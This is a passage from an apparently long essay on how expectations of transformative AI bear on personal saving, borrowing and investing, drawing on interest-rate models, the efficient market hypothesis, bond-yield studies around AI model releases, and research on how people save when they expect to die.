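Households can't fully insure themselves either, because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry privately, and some of the companies that will replace workers don't exist yet. Trammell and Patel note that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They also point out that the gains from a new technology often go to people other than its developers. For example, most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

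The insurance can also lose much of its value before anyone needs it. Nvidia's shares fell by more than half in both 2018 and 2022, and *AI stocks could crash* put the chance of another such fall at about 15% a year, judging by option prices at the time. A fall would be tolerable if it happened because AI had disappointed, since people's jobs would then be safer. But shares can also fall while AI keeps improving and still threatens people's jobs, for example because investors had paid too much for them or because competition reduces AI companies' profits.

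*Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* quotes Mowshowitz, who advises on moral grounds against investing in any AI company that might be short of funding, because the money speeds up AI. This objection matters little for someone who buys a few Nvidia shares from another investor. It applies most strongly to young private companies, which households would need to own to insure themselves better.

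### Adding the capital-dependent future to the formula

The savings model's *p*, the chance that savings will matter, should include both the ordinary future and the capital-dependent one. Suppose someone puts 20% on the ordinary future, 30% on the capital-dependent one, and the rest on doom or abundance. If they count only the ordinary future, *p* is 0.2 and they should save 0.2/1.2, or a sixth of their income. If they count both, *p* is 0.5 and they should save 0.5/1.5, or a third. For someone who gives retirement a fifth of the weight of working life, the savings rate rises from about 4% of income to about 9%.

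If wages end before retirement age, the best amount to save is higher because savings have to last longer. If they must last twice as long in the capital-dependent future, the logarithmic model gives that 30% double weight, and the best amount rises to 44% of income.

Very high returns can instead reduce the need to save. They make no difference in the logarithmic model, but the more cautious saver from the previous section would need to put aside very little if savings grew a thousandfold. This is Kokotajlo's point about planets in another form. The table assumes no pension or universal income, and gives retirement the same weight as working life.

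| Futures in which savings matter | Logarithmic saver | Cautious saver |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only (20%) | 17% | 31% |
| Ordinary (20%) and capital-dependent (30%) | 33% | 41% |
| The same, but savings must last twice as long without wages | 44% | 54% |
| The same as the second row, but savings grow a thousandfold without wages | 33% | 31% |

The 30% is easy to overestimate because it requires AI to destroy wages and people to survive, keep what they own, and receive too little from the government to live on comfortably. Someone might put the chance that wages collapse and people survive at 60%, the chance that savers then keep their property at 70%, and the chance that those savers get no adequate universal income at 70%. Multiplying these gives about 29%. Lowering both 70% figures to 50% gives 15%, and the logarithmic saver should then save about 26% of their income instead of a third.

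## What do interest rates and savers' behaviour show?

If millions of people expected AI to kill them or make them rich, they would save less. Lenders would then have less money to lend, so interest rates would rise. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that we can therefore use real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to tell whether investors expect transformative AI.

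They started from a standard equation in macroeconomics, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the rate of economic growth. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future because they are impatient or may not live to see it. *σ* measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. In the logarithmic model from the earlier sections, *σ* = 1, so people who expect to be 1% richer next year want an extra percentage point of interest before they will lend.

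If *σ* is 1 and *ρ* is 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%.

The risk of extinction raises *ρ* instead. Suppose that there is a 50% chance everyone dies within a year, and that incomes otherwise stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 and promises to repay $20 a year later breaks even on average, so people would want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

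### What rates should be, and what they are

Chow and colleagues model an economy in which the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The model's 30-year real interest rate is 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% under Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast of when it will arrive. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

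The model's rate is too high even without AI, so the increase is more informative than the level.

| Chance of transformative AI, as seen in early 2023 | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13.0 points |

The increase in interest rates is roughly the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, and someone who thinks their savings have a 13% chance of becoming useless each year wants an interest rate about 13 percentage points higher. The rate is nearly the same whether they agree with Soares or with Musk. With Cotra's dates for transformative AI, it is 5.8% if AI never causes extinction and 6.3% if it always does.

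The model treats savings as almost worthless once transformative AI arrives, so it leaves out the capital-dependent future. Rates could rise in that future too, as they did in Maresca's 2025 model, in which people race to save. High rates would therefore not prove that people had given up on saving.

Real rates have risen since the post appeared. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. The increase since the end of 2022 is about what the model implies for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But Halperin thinks rates probably rose mainly because central banks were fighting inflation, and partly because AI companies were borrowing to build data centers. A Reuters columnist, also writing in 2026, gave AI investment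 more weight, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that it would total $7.6 trillion over five years.

The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates* (2024) that real rates would rise for a considerable time. One reason he gave, in *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?*, was that an AI boom would create enormous demand for capital spending. If he is right, rates can rise even if people still plan for the future, because companies are offering savers higher returns, which is a reason to save.

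An earlier post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen runs with Alex Tabarrok, was more doubtful. *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) suggested that the owners of capital capture little of the gain from truly fundamental inventions, and asked, "Was Gutenberg a billionaire?" It also noted that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries, despite periods of rapid progress.

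There is some evidence that expected growth raises real interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth. It found the same link when news of valuable patents changed growth expectations. But no forecasters in these countries expected anything like 30% growth, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. The paper also acknowledges that it badly violates Cowen's law that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong".

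### If the markets are wrong

The "EMH" in the post's title is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market consistently. If it holds for long-term bonds, low rates are evidence against short AGI timelines, and people who expect AGI soon should reconsider. If it doesn't, they should save less, borrow while loans are cheap, or bet that rates will rise.

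Chow and colleagues leaned towards trusting the market. They estimated that if rates ought to be three percentage points higher, there was easily $1 trillion to be made by betting against US government bonds, and they doubted that traders would pass up so much profit. They did know of one person who had taken the bet, Paul Christiano, who had written that he was betting against 30-year government bonds or had done so in the past.

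Mowshowitz disagreed in *On AI and Interest Rates* (2023), arguing that most investors had never thought about transformative AI, rather than having considered and rejected it. The stock market didn't peak until 20 February 2020, even though Covid had been in the news for weeks. He said that many traders at Jane Street, a large trading firm, knew the arguments about AI, but that their trades finished long before AI would affect them.

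He also thought the bet was a poor one, because it would return only about 10% even on favorable assumptions. He thought shares in companies that would profit from AI were a better choice, and he was right. The rise in real rates up to March 2026 would have cut the price of long-term inflation-linked bonds by roughly a fifth, so someone betting against them would have gained about that much before costs. Nvidia's shares rose more than tenfold in the three years to the end of 2025.

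Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, as Mowshowitz's post also reports, that even someone who knows the world is about to end will struggle to profit from it. A bet on higher rates pays off only if other people become convinced while the bettor still has time to spend the money. Chow and colleagues had expected this objection and answered that it holds only if AI takes over very suddenly. They added that the case for borrowing doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind.

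Low rates are better evidence of what most people with money believe than of whether they are right. A thousand AI researchers with $1 million each would own $1 billion of the world's roughly $500 trillion in wealth, so they could all stop saving without moving the rate. Low rates also add little evidence beyond the economists' forecasts of nearly normal growth, since many bond investors rely on forecasts like those.

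### Should believers borrow?

Mowshowitz mostly advised against taking on debt, except for a mortgage. Borrowers have to repay a loan in the futures where they are still alive and money still matters. Someone who borrows until 2033 has to prepare to repay the loan in case 2033 is an ordinary year, so they don't have much more to spend in the meantime. If they expected AGI by 2033 and it arrives in 2036, they will have been nearly right but will still have had to repay the loan.

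The Ramsey rule gives a rough test of whether borrowing makes sense. Someone who sees a 50% chance of either doom or abundance within ten years faces a risk of about 7% a year. If they add 1% for impatience and expect no pay rises, they should be willing to borrow at a real interest rate of up to about 8%. Many mortgages pass that test, but a credit card that charges 20% does not. The test applies only to the first few dollars, because each further dollar borrowed makes the borrower poorer in the futures where they have to repay it. The woman with $5 million in an earlier section gained the equivalent of only 3% more spending from using her money sooner, even though she paid no interest.

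Mowshowitz took out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5% in 2021, and wrote in *On AI and Interest Rates* that it had since made him more money than all his other income combined. He would have wanted the loan anyway, but AI made him keener. He also recommended keeping savings easy to reach, because having a lot of capital would be good if real rates did soar. At a real rate of 10%, $10,000 would grow to about $16,000 in five years. Someone who expects rates to jump well before AGI arrives therefore has a reason to save now.

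### Bond yields fell when new AI models came out

If investors expect AI to bring doom or abundance, news of faster AI progress should raise interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major model releases. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

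The economists then checked how Metaculus forecasts had moved around each release. The median forecast date for AGI moved earlier for 17 of the releases and later for 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Changes in yields around the other 13 were too small to distinguish from chance.

To see whether luck could explain the overall result, Andrews and Farboodi drew thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. Using 15 trading days on either side of each date, the probability that random dates would produce changes as large as the real ones was about 4%, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, it was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck. Some results also lose statistical significance if particular sets of two or three releases are left out. The pattern is suggestive, but it is based on only 30 dates in three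 eventful years.

In the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors now expect less growth or think doom and abundance less likely. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced an early version of the paper with the word "No". But the 2026 version concludes that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI would not otherwise be expected to move government bonds.

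The simple theory also gives implausible numbers. If changing fears of doom and hopes of abundance explain the whole fall, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or abundance by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over all 30 releases. Investors would have had to put that chance at about 3% a year or more before ChatGPT came out, and then lower their estimate as AI got better.

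There are several other possible explanations:

- **Precautionary saving.** People who are less sure about their future income may save more to be safe. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper recognises that uncertainty about AI can lower rates in this way. But their own calculations suggest that it explains little of the fall.
- **Gains that go to other people.** In Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people who rely on safe bonds may become poorer and want to save more.
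- **Rich people's savings.** The economist Ricardo Caballero points out that wealthy households save a larger share of what they have. If AI makes them richer, they save more, and rates fall.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, so investors might accept lower interest. However, the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

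The appendix to the 2026 version of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's paper also mentions models in which growth brings new kinds of goods and interest rates stay flat or fall. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, made a similar point. If a dollar will buy much better things in the future, such as medicine that adds decades to life, people have a reason to save it.

In related work, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of proprietary models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. That would fit the idea that rates depend on who gets the gains from AI, though there are other possible explanations. In most of these accounts, good news about AI makes at least some people save more.

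Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, fit a model to technology companies' investment. The five largest in the United States invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice as much in 2026, and they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In the model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but with a lot of risk, and the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Under the Ramsey rule with *σ* = 1, it would rise by about five points if growth went from 2% to 7%. The increase is smaller in the model because people who face an uncertain future will accept low returns on something safe.

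Modest interest rates are therefore compatible with investors expecting very fast growth, but much harder to reconcile with most investors being confident of extinction or of widely shared 30% growth within ten years. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that growth of 10% or more would certainly push rates up a lot, while 5% would be hard to detect. In Maresca's 2026 model, growth of 10% or more can occur without a large rise in rates, but only if the people who rely on bonds miss out on the gains, and those people would have good reason to save for retirement.

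### Do people save less when they expect to die?

The interest-rate argument assumes that people save less when they doubt they will be alive to spend the money. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod compared US saving with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans saved less when the clock was nearer midnight. He later found that saving was also lower in countries where more people expected a world war.

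Both results fit the theory, but the clock had moved only about a dozen times, and taxes, inflation and pensions were changing at the same time. Countries also differ in many ways besides their fear of war. Chow and colleagues thought the studies of nuclear fear and other disasters had severe limitations. A nuclear war could also leave survivors who needed their savings, so fear of one might lead some people to save more.

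They put more trust in studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare people who had access to it with people who didn't yet. Longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. But the treatment could also have kept people well enough to work, giving them more money to save.

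Another study in Malawi avoided that problem by changing only what people believed. Researchers gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. This is the closest of these studies to the question about AI, though it tested good news rather than bad.

Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that reduces life expectancy to around 60, provides evidence about how people plan after bad news. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. That is a large effect, but it concerns education rather than retirement saving. The disease also disables people for years before it kills them, so a degree may be worth less to them even while they are alive.

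These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. But they can't show how much a forecast about AI would change anyone's saving, and none of them tests what people do when they expect to become rich. Expecting human extinction might reduce saving more than expecting only one's own death, because people who expect to die often save for their children.

A well-known story about the Cold War is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz wrote in his 2023 advice that the nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, skipped their pension contributions because they expected to die before they could use the money. A reader who had looked for a source and found none asked him for one. If the story is true, a planner who was 30 in 1960 would have reached 65 in 1995, after the Cold War ended, with a smaller pension than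 if they had kept contributing.
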